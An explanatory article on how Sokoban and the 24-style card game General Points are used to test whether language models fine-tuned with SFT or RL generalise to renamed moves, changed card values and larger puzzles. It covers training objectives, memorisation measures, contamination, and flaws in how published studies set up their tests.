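# Sokoban and General Points as tests of out-of-distribution generalisation in fine-tuned language models

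## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to generalise?

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares of a grid. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen language model to play it on 6×6 boards with one box, and the trained model solved 98% of such boards. They then renamed the moves, so that the model had to answer 1 for up, 2 for down, 3 for left and 4 for right. The model solved none of the boards in this version, even though they were no harder and the prompt listed what the numbers meant.

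Researchers use Sokoban and General Points, a card game in which the player must make 24 from four cards, to test what a language model learns from fine-tuning on a narrow task. In both games, they can change one thing between training and testing and keep everything else the same. A model that copes with the change has generalised in one of the several senses of the word.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

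A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. *RLP* (2025), which proposes an addition to this objective, says it is still the standard one for pre-training.

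Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model further to adapt it to a particular job, and needs far less data than pre-training. Lin and colleagues used 3,981 pairs of a board position and a good move for Sokoban, and 10,000 solved hands for General Points. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which shows the model answers to reproduce, and reinforcement learning (RL), which scores the model's own attempts. In the formulas below, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The $\pi$ stands for "policy", the RL term for the model.

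### Supervised fine-tuning

In SFT each training example pairs a prompt $x$ with a reference answer $y^*$. Training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. For each token $y^*_t$ of the reference answer, the formula takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that token after the prompt and the earlier reference tokens. It then adds up these logarithms and flips the sign. The result is called the negative log-likelihood of the reference answer. Suppose a reference answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36, and the loss is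 $-\ln 0.36$, or about 1.02. A model that gave all three tokens a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Pre-training uses the same loss on different text, and *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives a single next-token objective for both pre-training and SFT.

The SFT loss compares the model's output only with the reference answer. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hand with the cards 5, 4, 10 and 7, which has (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 as one solution. The formula 4 + 10 × (7 − 5) is equally correct, but if only the first is in the training data, SFT moves probability towards it and away from the second, as it would with a wrong answer.

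A reference answer can give only the final answer, or it can also include the reasoning that leads to it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced the term "chain of thought" (CoT) for a series of intermediate reasoning steps written out before an answer. They did not train the model, but put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model followed the pattern. Training directly on such steps later became common. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of that work, write the target as $y = [r; a]$, where $r$ is the reasoning and $a$ is the final answer. Answer-only training leaves out $r$. The loss is the same in both cases, but the model learns to predict different things. In Sokoban, the answer-only target is a single move, while most of a chain-of-thought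 target is the reasoning for that move.

### Reinforcement learning

RL needs no reference answer. The model writes an answer of its own, a program checks it, and the check produces a number, the reward $r(x,y)$. Training tries to make the expected reward as large as possible:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right]$$

The answers are sampled from the model being trained ($y\sim\pi_\theta$), so they change as it changes. Both correct formulas for the hand above earn the same reward. Many versions of the objective also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, as does the one in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

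The trainer samples some answers, then raises the probability of those that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. An answer's advantage is how much better it did than expected. The two algorithms relevant to these games differ mainly in how they set that expectation.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the reward the model can expect from any given point. PPO collects a batch of attempts, then makes several rounds of updates on it. Reusing the batch saves effort, but the model can move so far from the version that made the attempts that the advantages calculated from them are no longer reliable. PPO therefore stops rewarding changes to an action's probability once the ratio of new to old leaves a narrow band, typically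 0.8 to 1.2. If an action had a probability of 0.10, the training objective stops improving once the probability rises above 0.12 for a good action or falls below 0.08 for a bad one. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this band and −0.39 with no limit.

PPO's second network is usually about as large as the model itself, which makes it expensive. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. GRPO puts the same question to the model several times and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. For $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

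$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Every token of the answer gets this same advantage, and PPO's limit on the ratio stays in place. Suppose the model gives four answers to the hand 5, 4, 10, 7, and a correct one earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433.

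| Sampled answer | Result | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 | 24 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 7 + 5 + 10 + 4 | 26 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 10 × 4 − 7 − 5 | 28 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| (10 − 5) × 4 + 7 | 27 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If two of the four had been right, the advantages would have been +1 for those and −1 for the others, so a success counts for more when it is rare. The scale of the reward does not affect the advantages. Lin and colleagues' scheme gives 5 points for a correct formula and 1 for a formula that uses the right numbers but misses the target, and the last column would be the same under it.

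If all four answers fail in the same way, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the hand. A model that almost never succeeds therefore learns very little from GRPO. Lin and colleagues had this problem with their base models, which struggled to earn any positive reward, and solved it by running ten steps of SFT on chain-of-thought answers before RL. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), who used PPO in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, also ran SFT first. So "RL" in these experiments nearly always means some SFT followed by RL, and comparing the two methods means comparing ways to continue training after the initial SFT.

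Researchers choose how long to fine-tune a model, and they can study the effect of that choice by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Jin and colleagues tested SFT checkpoints numbered from 0 to 1,600 and also started separate RL runs from them. Each success rate is measured on one checkpoint, even when people quote it as a fact about a method.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

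A test is in-distribution (ID) if its instances are new but come from the same source as the training instances, for example other six-by-six Sokoban boards with one box and the usual commands. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its instances differ from the training instances in some specified way. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) defines OOD problems as all generalisation problems that are not in-distribution, so the label doesn't specify the size or kind of difference. In Chu and colleagues' OOD test of General Points, the jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13, after training in which they all counted as 10. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, train models on mathematics and use "OOD" for tests of programming and science, so their OOD scores can't be meaningfully compared with those of Chu and colleagues.

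Behind the shared label are different achievements, and "generalisation" can refer to any of them:

- **New instances of the same game.** The model meets a board or a hand that was not in its training data, under the rules it trained on. This is the ID test, and the Qwen model passed it with 98%.
- **Changed versions of the game.** The moves have new names, the face cards have new values, the board is larger or there are more cards. The same model scored zero on one such version.
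- **Different tasks altogether.** Hou and colleagues train on mathematics problems and then test on twelve other benchmarks, among them science questions and the planning of actions.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) divides generalisation more finely, sorting studies of language processing into six types, including generalisation across languages and the ability to combine known parts in new ways. For the two games, the threefold division is enough, provided it is used consistently. A model can succeed at one of the three and fail at the next, as the Sokoban case shows. Most experiments with the games concern changed versions. Jin and colleagues, who use General Points heavily, describe such controlled tasks as diagnostic environments. They do not treat them as the only evidence about reasoning in general, and also ran public benchmarks.

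### Memorisation

Memorisation is the usual opposite of generalisation in this debate, and its meaning has also shifted. Chu and colleagues define it narrowly, in a footnote, as a model's capacity to generate near-exact copies of training examples, but their rule-change experiments measure how far the success rate falls when the rule changes. A model that still counts a king as 10 after the prompt has made it 13 is applying an old rule, but it is not necessarily copying an old answer and may be solving a hand it has never seen.

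Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, made the looser usage precise. They worked with knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which one must deduce who is telling the truth and who is lying, and they changed each puzzle slightly while keeping its difficulty and the principle behind it. Their memorisation score is

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc}\times(1-\text{CR})$$

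where Acc is the share of the original puzzles that the model solves and CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 40 of the 90 survive the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5.

Memorisation in this sense does not exclude generalisation. Xie and colleagues found that as fine-tuning went on, the models memorised more of the training puzzles and also got better at unseen ones. A high memorisation score also does not prove that the model has stored solutions. When one of the changes to the puzzles stated that knights always lie, accuracy fell almost to zero. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models kept treating knights as honest, as knights usually are, but the score still counts this failure as memorisation.

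### The dispute

Chu et al. argue that SFT memorises its training data, whereas RL learns rules that carry over to new variants. Lin et al., Hou et al. and Ren et al. reply that much of this contrast comes from how people have run SFT, in particular the choice and amount of training data, the length of training and the strength of the starting model. Ren et al. call the question "does SFT generalize?" under-specified without those conditions.

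## How do the two games work, and why are they used as tests?

### The rules of Sokoban

A Sokoban board is a grid of wall and floor squares with a player, one or more boxes and an equal number of target squares. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull a box, and wins when every box is on a target.

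The player can only push boxes, not pull them, so a single push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The board below is the size Lin and colleagues used for training, shown as the text a language model receives. A # is a wall, _ is floor, P is the player, X is the box and O is the target.

```
######
#____#
#_PX_#
#__O_#
#____#
######
```

Three moves solve it: Up, Right, Down. The first two take the player round to the square above the box, and the third pushes the box onto the target. If the player moves Right straight away, the board looks like this:

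```
######
#____#
#__PX#
#__O_#
#____#
######
```

The box now touches the right-hand wall. To push it back to the left, the player would have to stand on its right, where the wall is. The player can still push the box up and down along the wall, but the target is one column further in, so no sequence of moves can solve the puzzle. The game does not stop, and the model can keep moving with no sign that it has lost.

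On this board, the same thing happens whenever the box reaches the outer ring of floor squares. The puzzle therefore becomes unsolvable once the box is on any of those twelve squares, and only the four in the middle are safe. Other mistakes do little harm. For example, a player who begins with Left can step back, wasting only two moves.

### How a model plays it

Lin and colleagues base their prompt on one from *RAGEN* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a system for training language models with RL on interactive tasks. The prompt explains the symbols and the rules, lists the four permitted answers and gives the current board. The model replies with one move. A program carries out the move and puts the new board into the next prompt, until all the boxes are on targets or the model has used 30 moves. Only a complete solution counts as a success.

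The SFT examples have the same form. A search program solves a board, and each position on the way to the solution becomes a prompt, with the program's next move as the reference answer. According to the main text of the paper, the program uses breadth-first search, which checks all positions one move away, then all positions two moves away, and so always finds a shortest solution. According to the appendix, it uses depth-first search, which follows one sequence of moves as far as it can before trying another, and may find a longer solution first. The appendix also says the generator makes boards of up to 10×10 with up to two boxes, whereas the main text restricts the training examples to 6×6 boards with one box. Presumably the larger boards are for the tests.

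The prompt lists rewards too: −0.1 for each move, +1 for a box on a target and +10 for finishing. By this scheme the three-move solution above earns 10.7. For RL training, however, Lin and colleagues describe a different score: 1 for a move that matches the search program's move, 0.1 for any other move in the right format, and 0 for the rest. This version of RL therefore does depend on reference answers: when two moves are equally good, the model earns the full reward only for the one that the program happened to choose. (The appendix also describes the RL data as having no precomputed solutions, which is hard to reconcile with this reward.)

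### Board size and difficulty

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1998 proof that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with board size, and no known method solves all large boards quickly. The proof concerns boards of any size, so it is little guide to the difficulty of a 6×6 board, which a computer can search completely in an instant.

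For small boards it is more useful to count positions. If a board has $n$ floor squares and $k$ boxes, the player can stand on any of the $n$ squares and the boxes can occupy any $k$ of the remaining $n-1$. It does not matter which box is which, so the number of arrangements is

$$N = n\binom{n-1}{k}$$

A wall runs around the edge of every board, so a 6×6 board has at most 16 floor squares (4×4) and a 10×10 board has at most 64 (8×8).

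| Board | Boxes | Calculation | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 1 | 16 × 15 | 240 |
| 6×6 | 2 | 16 × 105 | 1,680 |
| 10×10 | 1 | 64 × 63 | 4,032 |
| 10×10 | 2 | 64 × 1,953 | 124,992 |

These are upper limits, since most boards also have interior walls. In the example above, 180 of the 240 arrangements are already lost because the box is on a fatal square. There are twelve such squares, and for each one the player can be on any of the other fifteen squares.

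The number of arrangements grows about 520-fold from the smallest board to the largest. This would make little difference to a search program, but a model that has to name a move without writing anything down cannot run such a search. Larger boards also require more good moves in a row, because boxes have further to travel. If a model picked a good move 99% of the time and every bad move made the board unsolvable, it would solve about 90% of the boards that need 10 moves and 74% of those that need 30.

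### The rules of General Points

In General Points, the model receives four playing cards and must write a formula that equals 24, using each card's number exactly once. It may add, subtract, multiply, divide and use brackets. Chu and colleagues deal the hands from a standard 52-card deck and use a solver to ensure that each hand has at least one solution.

The answer has to be in JSON, a standard text format for labelled data, with three fields. For a hand that Jin and colleagues give as an example, under the training rule that a king counts as 10, a correct answer is:

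```
{"cards": [1, 3, "K", 6],
 "number": [1, 3, 10, 6],
 "formula": "(10*3)-(6/1)=24"}
```

The second field shows what values the model has given the cards, separately from how it combines them. If the prompt makes the king worth 13, the field should contain 13, and the formula must also change, for example to (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3. A model that still writes 10 has made a mistake before doing any arithmetic.

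A program checks the answer and gives a graded reward. The schemes in the two main papers differ in one respect:

| Answer | Chu and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct formula | +5 | +5 |
| Right numbers, but the result is not 24 | −1 | +1 |
| Numbers that are not in the hand | −2 | −2 |
| Not a legal formula | −3 | −3 |

Chu and colleagues give a formula with the right numbers but the wrong result only one point more than a formula with the wrong numbers. Lin and colleagues give it three points more, so their models get more credit for reading the cards correctly.

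The two papers also allow different numbers of attempts. Lin and colleagues allow one answer per hand, while Chu and colleagues allow up to five. After a wrong answer, the checker's message is added to the prompt and the model tries again, and the hand counts as a success if any of the five answers is correct. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 10% chance of success on each would solve 10% of hands with one attempt and about 41% with five.

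A sample prompt that Chu and colleagues print for the changed rule first sets the jack, queen and king at 11, 12 and 13, but then counts them as 10 in its description of the answer format. The error may be only in the printed example. If the tests used the same wording, the model was given two conflicting rules, and some of its failures to apply the new one would be due to the prompt. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by filling in both parts of the prompt from a single setting.

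### Counting the formulas

The number of possible formulas gives a rough idea of how hard a hand is. Four cards can stand in 4! = 24 orders. Each of the three gaps between them takes one of four operators, which makes 4³ = 64 combinations. There are five ways to place the brackets:

- ((a b) c) d
- (a (b c)) d
- (a b) (c d)
- a ((b c) d)
- a (b (c d))

Altogether that is

$$4! \times 4^3 \times 5 = 7{,}680$$

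With five cards there are 120 orders, four gaps and 14 ways to place the brackets:

$$5! \times 4^4 \times 14 = 430{,}080$$

One extra card thus multiplies the number of candidate formulas by 56. Many candidates are equivalent, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, and a hand with two equal cards has fewer distinct formulas. A five-card hand can also have more correct formulas than a four-card hand, so the chance that a random formula is correct does not necessarily fall by a factor of 56. The count measures how many formulas a model would have to check if it tried every candidate.

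### Two different kinds of task

In Sokoban, the model makes a series of small decisions and sees the result of each one. It can recover from a wasted step, but not from a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable. In Lin and colleagues' version of General Points, the model gives a single answer and gets no feedback, though any correct formula is accepted.

A random choice among the four moves in Sokoban has a fair chance of being a good one, while a random formula in General Points will rarely make 24. This is one reason a score of, say, 20% does not mean the same thing in the two games.

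A change in the instructions also affects the two games differently. In Sokoban, when numbers replace the names of the moves, the solution to the small board above becomes 1, 4, 2 instead of Up, Right, Down. The route is the same, so the model only has to translate it. In General Points, when a king changes from 10 to 13, the old formula no longer works and the model has to find a new one. A model could therefore understand the new card values perfectly and still fail because it is poor at the arithmetic they require.

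Finding the same pattern in both games is better evidence than finding it in only one, because the pattern is then less likely to depend on planning, arithmetic or the number of turns.

### Where the games come from

General Points grew out of Points24, which *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced for models that take both images and text. In Points24 the model sees a picture of four cards and builds its formula by adding one number, operator or bracket per step, for at most 20 steps. It earns 10 points for a correct formula and loses 1 for an illegal step or a wrong result. Some hands have no solution, so even a perfect player could not score 100%.

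Points24 was at first too hard to be very useful for comparing methods. A model with seven billion parameters solved 2.6% of hands after SFT and 2.3% after RL, and the commercial models GPT-4V and Gemini solved none. Zhai and colleagues attribute most of the failures to misread cards or faulty reasoning. In *GTR-Turbo*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) later reached 53.5% with a newer model of the same size that started at 22% after SFT. They trained it for twice as many steps as earlier work and had it learn from a blend of its own past checkpoints.

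Chu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Points24, made the task easier to study. They added a version that presents the cards as text, so that arithmetic can be tested separately from image recognition. They also let the model write the whole formula at once and removed the unsolvable hands. Points24 already had a setting to count the face cards as 11, 12 and 13, and Chu and colleagues used it to test generalisation by training models on one rule for face cards and testing them on the other.

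Wang and colleagues brought Sokoban into this line of work while studying mainly why RL becomes unstable when a model acts over several turns. They trained on 6×6 boards with one box and tested on larger boards and on boards with different symbols. Lin and colleagues reused the prompt but renamed the moves instead of the symbols on the board.

### The case for simple games

Jin and colleagues prefer such games for close study because the rules are known, the difference between training and test is explicit, and testing many checkpoints is feasible. They also expect fewer doubts about what the model saw in pre-training.

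The explicit difference is probably the most valuable of these. It is hard to say how many ways two published sets of mathematics problems differ, so a drop in score from one to the other has many possible causes. But if a Sokoban score falls sharply when only the names of the moves have changed, the change of names must somehow be responsible.

Another advantage is that a program can check answers exactly, by simulating the moves in Sokoban or evaluating the formula in General Points. However, the check covers only the result. Wang and colleagues show a Sokoban game in which the model wrote that it needed to "push the target", which is impossible, and made several useless moves, but still received the reward for success because the box ended up in the right place.

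Researchers can also generate new instances at will, although the supply is much larger in Sokoban than in General Points. A 6×6 Sokoban board with one box has 16 inner squares, so there are 16 × 15 × 14 = 3,360 ways to place the player, the box and the target on different squares. Each of the other 13 inner squares can be wall or floor, which gives 3,360 × 2¹³, or about 27.5 million boards. Plenty remain even after excluding the many boards that have no solution.

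A pack of cards has 13 ranks, so there are only 1,820 different four-card hands, ignoring suits and order. Since the ten, jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, these hands contain just 715 different sets of numbers. Lin and colleagues train on 10,000 examples, an average of more than five per possible hand, drawn from the 800,000 in Chu and colleagues' data. The full data set must repeat many hands, since there are only 28,561 even if order counts. Unless the researchers hold some hands back, a hand in the in-distribution test is likely to be one the model has trained on, perhaps with the cards in another order. A high score on this test is therefore weaker evidence of skill than a high score on new Sokoban boards.

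Testing is cheap compared with training. Jin and colleagues use 234 test hands, which a model can answer quickly, whereas each of their RL runs takes 24 hours on four high-end graphics processors. Because of this cost they made their most detailed comparison of checkpoints with only one model and one game. A small test also leaves room for chance. Chu and colleagues estimate the standard error of a success rate $P$ on $N$ hands as

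$$\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{N}}$$

A success rate of 15% on 234 hands has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so a difference of two or three points between two checkpoints may well be luck.

### Have the models seen the games before?

A test is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's pre-training data. The model can then recall an answer without working it out. Jin and colleagues argue that controlled games reduce this risk, and Wang and colleagues write that Sokoban has "minimal overlap with pretraining data".

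The games themselves are probably not new to the models. Making 24 from four cards is a well-known pastime, and researchers were generating Sokoban puzzles by computer in the 1990s. The training data of a model trained on much of the internet almost certainly included the rules of both games, advice on how to play and many worked examples. For General Points, it may also have included the exact hands used in the test, since a table of solutions for all 1,820 hands would fit on a single web page. A random Sokoban board is much less likely to have been included.

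Larger models did much better than small ones on Wang and colleagues' language-based tasks but only slightly better on Sokoban. Wang and colleagues infer from this that the overlap is small and the larger models had little relevant knowledge to draw on. But the same result would follow if the models knew the game well and could not plan, or if the RL training was unstable, as the paper reports.

Models that were not fine-tuned on the games provide better evidence. GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024, solved 27.7% of the simple Sokoban boards in tests by Wang and colleagues, and only 2.5% of the Points24 hands in *GTR-Turbo*, by Wei and colleagues. Whatever GPT-4o had read about the games did not give it ready answers that it could use. This doesn't settle the matter for General Points, because GPT-4o had to read the cards from pictures and build the formula step by step.

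Contamination can also affect which version of a game is unfamiliar. The rule that counts face cards as 11, 12 and 13 does not appear in the fine-tuning data, but it is a common way to number the cards, and Lin and colleagues call it "Regular". It may have appeared more often in the model's pre-training data than the rule used in fine-tuning. If so, success on this version could partly reflect pre-training, and failure would be more striking.

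Contamination is a smaller problem than it looks for the comparison between SFT and RL, because both methods start from the same pre-trained model and it would raise both scores. It would not necessarily raise them equally, since a model that has memorised a few solutions earns more reward early in RL.

### Why Sokoban scores from different papers do not compare

"Sokoban" can refer to quite different tests. Three set-ups show how much can vary:

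| | Wang and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Monti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic board | 6×6, one box | 6×6, one box | Corridor one square wide and 5 to 100 long, one box |
| Moves per reply | Up to 5 | 1 | The whole solution |
| Limit | 10 moves in 5 turns | 30 moves | 32,768 tokens, including reasoning |
| Success | Box on target | Box on target | Exact match with the shortest solution |
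| Player and box | P and X | P and X | @ and $ |
| Models | Fine-tuned on the game | Fine-tuned on the game | Not fine-tuned on the game |

The number of moves per turn affects the success rate. When Wang and colleagues varied it on the same boards, the rate was 12.1% with one move per turn, 33.6% with six and 22.3% with seven. The low score for single moves is to be expected, because a model with five turns can then make only five moves and cannot solve a board that needs six. Lin and colleagues also ask for one move per turn, but they allow 30 moves.

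The two papers report different success rates for SFT even on the ordinary 6×6 boards. Wang and colleagues got 74.6%, while Lin's Qwen model reached 98%. Wang and colleagues mostly used a 0.5-billion-parameter model for Sokoban, about a fourteenth the size of that Qwen model, and they trained only a small set of added parameters on 1,000 solutions. Because the setups differ in several ways, the gap cannot be attributed to any one difference.

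The corridor puzzles of Monti and colleagues are even further removed from ordinary Sokoban. The player starts at one end and the target is at the other, with the box between them, so the player only has to walk in one direction until the box reaches the target. No push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The model has to give the right number of moves without seeing the board change. The performance of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and another reasoning model, all from 2025, declined steadily once a solution needed more than 25 moves.

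Monti and colleagues suggest that the models lose count. If a model has a small probability $p$ of slipping at each square, it gets through a corridor of length $\ell$ with probability

$$(1-p)^{\ell}$$

With a 2% chance of a slip on each square, the chance of making no slips is 60% over 25 squares and 13% over 100. The scoring is also stricter than in the other two papers. A plan with one extra move counts as a failure because it doesn't match the shortest solution, even though the end wall stops the box and keeps it on the target.

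The number of possible arrangements of player and box is a guide to difficulty only among boards of the same general kind, such as those on which Lin and colleagues train and test their models. For example, a corridor with 100 floor squares has 4,950 arrangements, since the player always stays on the same side of the box. An open 10×10 board with one box has only 4,032, yet the corridor requires no planning.

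## How are wording, rules and size changed between training and test?

Lin and colleagues train a model on one version of each game and test it on twelve others, which they sort into three groups. An instruction variant gives the moves new names or the cards new values, and should be no harder than the training version. A difficulty variant keeps the wording but has a larger board, more boxes, more cards or larger numbers. A mixed variant changes the stated rule and adds numbers that never appeared on a card in training.

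| Version | Change from training | Group | What it should isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Numerical | 1 = up, 2 = down, 3 = left, 4 = right | Instruction | Whether the model uses the names listed in the prompt |
| Sokoban, Alphabetical | A = up, B = down, C = left, D = right | Instruction | The same, with letters |
| Sokoban, Random | `*` = up, `&` = down, 1 = left, M = right | Instruction | The same, with symbols that form no series |
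| LargerSokoban | 10×10 board, one box | Difficulty | Planning over longer routes |
| TwoBoxesSokoban | 6×6 board, two boxes | Difficulty | Handling boxes that can block each other |
| ComplexSokoban | 10×10 board, two boxes | Difficulty | Longer routes and two boxes together |
| General Points, All-5 | Jack, queen and king = 5 | Instruction | Whether the model uses the card values in the prompt |
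| General Points, All-7 | Jack, queen and king = 7 | Instruction | The same, with another familiar number |
| General Points, All-12 | Jack, queen and king = 12 | Mixed | A new card value that is also an unseen number |
| General Points, Regular | Jack = 11, queen = 12, king = 13 | Mixed | The same, with three unseen numbers |
| General Points, Larger Number | At least one number from 14 to 19 | Difficulty | Arithmetic with unseen numbers |
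| General Points, Five Cards | Five cards instead of four | Difficulty | A larger search for a formula |

Lin and colleagues also built "fake" versions, which state new instructions but score by the training rules, as a diagnostic.

### One hand under five rules

Chu and colleagues also use the hand ace, 3, king, 6, which the previous section took from Jin and colleagues, as an example. The table shows how changing the king's value affects the hand's training answer, 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1.

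| King counts as | A correct formula | Result of the old formula with the new value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (training) | 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1 | 24 |
| 5 | 3 × 6 + 5 + 1 | 9 |
| 7 | 6 × (7 − 3) × 1 | 15 |
| 12 | 12 + 6 × (3 − 1) | 30 |
| 13 | 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 | 33 |

If the king is worth $k$, the old formula gives $3k-6$, which equals 24 only when $k$ is 10. A model that has memorised this answer fails whenever the rule gives the king a different value. Keeping the 10 in the formula also fails, because the checker rejects numbers that are not in the hand.

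A few old formulas still work when the card values change. For example, two kings, a 4 and a 6 make 24 as 4 × 6 + K − K whatever the king's value, although the model must write the new value instead of 10.

When the king counts as 5, the arithmetic problem is the same as for the hand ace, 3, 5, 6, which can occur in training. A model that follows the new rule can then use whatever it has learned about those four numbers. It cannot do this when the king counts as 12 or 13, because no training hand contains a card with that value. All-5 and All-7 therefore test little besides whether the model follows the new rule, while All-12 and Regular also test arithmetic with new numbers.

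### Unseen numbers

Even Lin and colleagues are inconsistent about where All-12 belongs. Their main text and results list it as mixed, but an appendix table lists it as an instruction variant. Mixed is the more defensible label. The choice matters because one of their Qwen models solved about 70% of hands when face cards counted as 5 or 7 but only 9% when they counted as 12, and an average over all three would hide that difference.

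The same problem affects the Regular rule, which Chu and colleagues used for their out-of-distribution test. They required at least one face card in every test hand, so that the model would have to calculate with numbers above 10 that were absent from training. The model can therefore fail this test because it ignores the new card values or because it is weak at arithmetic with the new numbers.

Lin and colleagues' other versions help separate the effect of a new rule from the effect of new numbers. All-5 and All-7 change the rule but add no new numbers, while Larger Number adds new numbers without relying on a new rule for the face cards. The comparison is inexact because Larger Number uses 14 to 19 rather than 11 to 13, and these numbers may be harder to work with. A closer control would keep the face cards at 10 and add plain number cards marked 11, 12 and 13.

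The "unseen" card values 11, 12 and 13 are also newer to some models than to others. A model trained only on answers never has to write these numbers, because its formulas contain only card values and the result. A model trained on chains of thought may have written all three many times as intermediate results, in steps such as 6 × (3 − 1) = 12, even though no card in training was worth 12.

### Different hands under different rules

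Changing the value of a card can make a hand impossible or easy to solve. Four face cards can't make 24 if each is worth 7 or 10, but they can if each is worth 5 (5 × 5 − 5 ÷ 5) or 12 (12 + 12 + 12 − 12). Both papers keep only hands with a solution, so changing the rule also changes which hands can appear in the test.

A larger face-card value does not always make the game harder. If face cards are worth 12, any two of them add up to 24, and the other two cards cancel out if they match, as in 12 + 12 + 8 − 8. The same shortcut works under the Regular rule with a jack and a king, or with two queens. Under the training rule, no two face cards make 24 by themselves.

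The All-5 rule also changes the mix of numbers. In a standard pack under the training rule, 16 of the 52 cards are worth 10 and four are worth 5. All-5 reverses these counts. All the numbers appear in training, but hands with several fives, which are rare there, become common.

About 34% of random four-card hands contain no face card, so a new rule for face cards doesn't affect them. Chu and colleagues exclude such hands from the out-of-distribution test but not from the ordinary one, so the two tests differ in the hands they include as well as in the rule. Lin and colleagues say that hands must contain a face card only when describing the mixed variants. Their All-5 and All-7 hands probably all contain one too, because a Llama model that solved 71% of ordinary hands solved no All-5 or All-7 hands. If the usual share of those hands had lacked face cards, the model should have solved many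 of them.

A fairer comparison would test the model on the same hands under every rule, using only hands that have a solution under all of them, such as ace, 3, king, 6. Some hands would still be harder under one rule than another, but the researchers could see which ones.

### New names for the moves

In Sokoban, the boards can stay the same when the moves are renamed, so its instruction variants isolate the change in wording better than those of General Points. Results still depend on which names are used. A Qwen model trained on chains of thought solved 80% of boards when the moves were named with numbers and 73% with letters, but only 22% with random symbols.

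A model may adopt some new names more easily than others, even though the puzzle is the same. One possible reason is tokenisation, the way a program cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. The program may join a symbol to a neighbouring space or bracket for some names but not for others. Another possible reason is that the names have associations from pre-training. A, B, C and D often label the answers to a multiple-choice question, and 1 to 4 often number a list, whereas `*`, `&`, 1 and M rarely appear together as a set of options.

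The part of the text that changes also matters. When Wang and colleagues changed the board symbols, their RL-trained model did almost as well as with the usual ones (31.6% against 33.6%, with up to six moves per turn). The new symbols change what the model reads, while Lin and colleagues' new names change what it has to write. Fine-tuning trains the model directly on what it writes, so a model could cope with one change and fail at the other.

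### Larger boards and more cards

The difficulty variants also change the wording slightly, so the model receives unfamiliar text as well as a larger puzzle. A 10×10 board takes 100 characters, compared with 36 for a 6×6 board, and the tokeniser may split a row of ten wall symbols differently from a row of six.

Every board has the same 30-move limit, so the longer routes on a large board leave fewer moves to spare. A model that makes a few unnecessary moves may solve a small board but run out of moves on a large one, even if it never pushes a box into a position that makes the puzzle unsolvable.

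In the Five Cards test, the printed prompt template fills in the number of cards from a setting, but its answer format always has four places for the cards and four for their values. If the tests used this template unchanged, the model had to use five cards but was shown a format for four. Some failures might then come from the format rather than from having more combinations to search.

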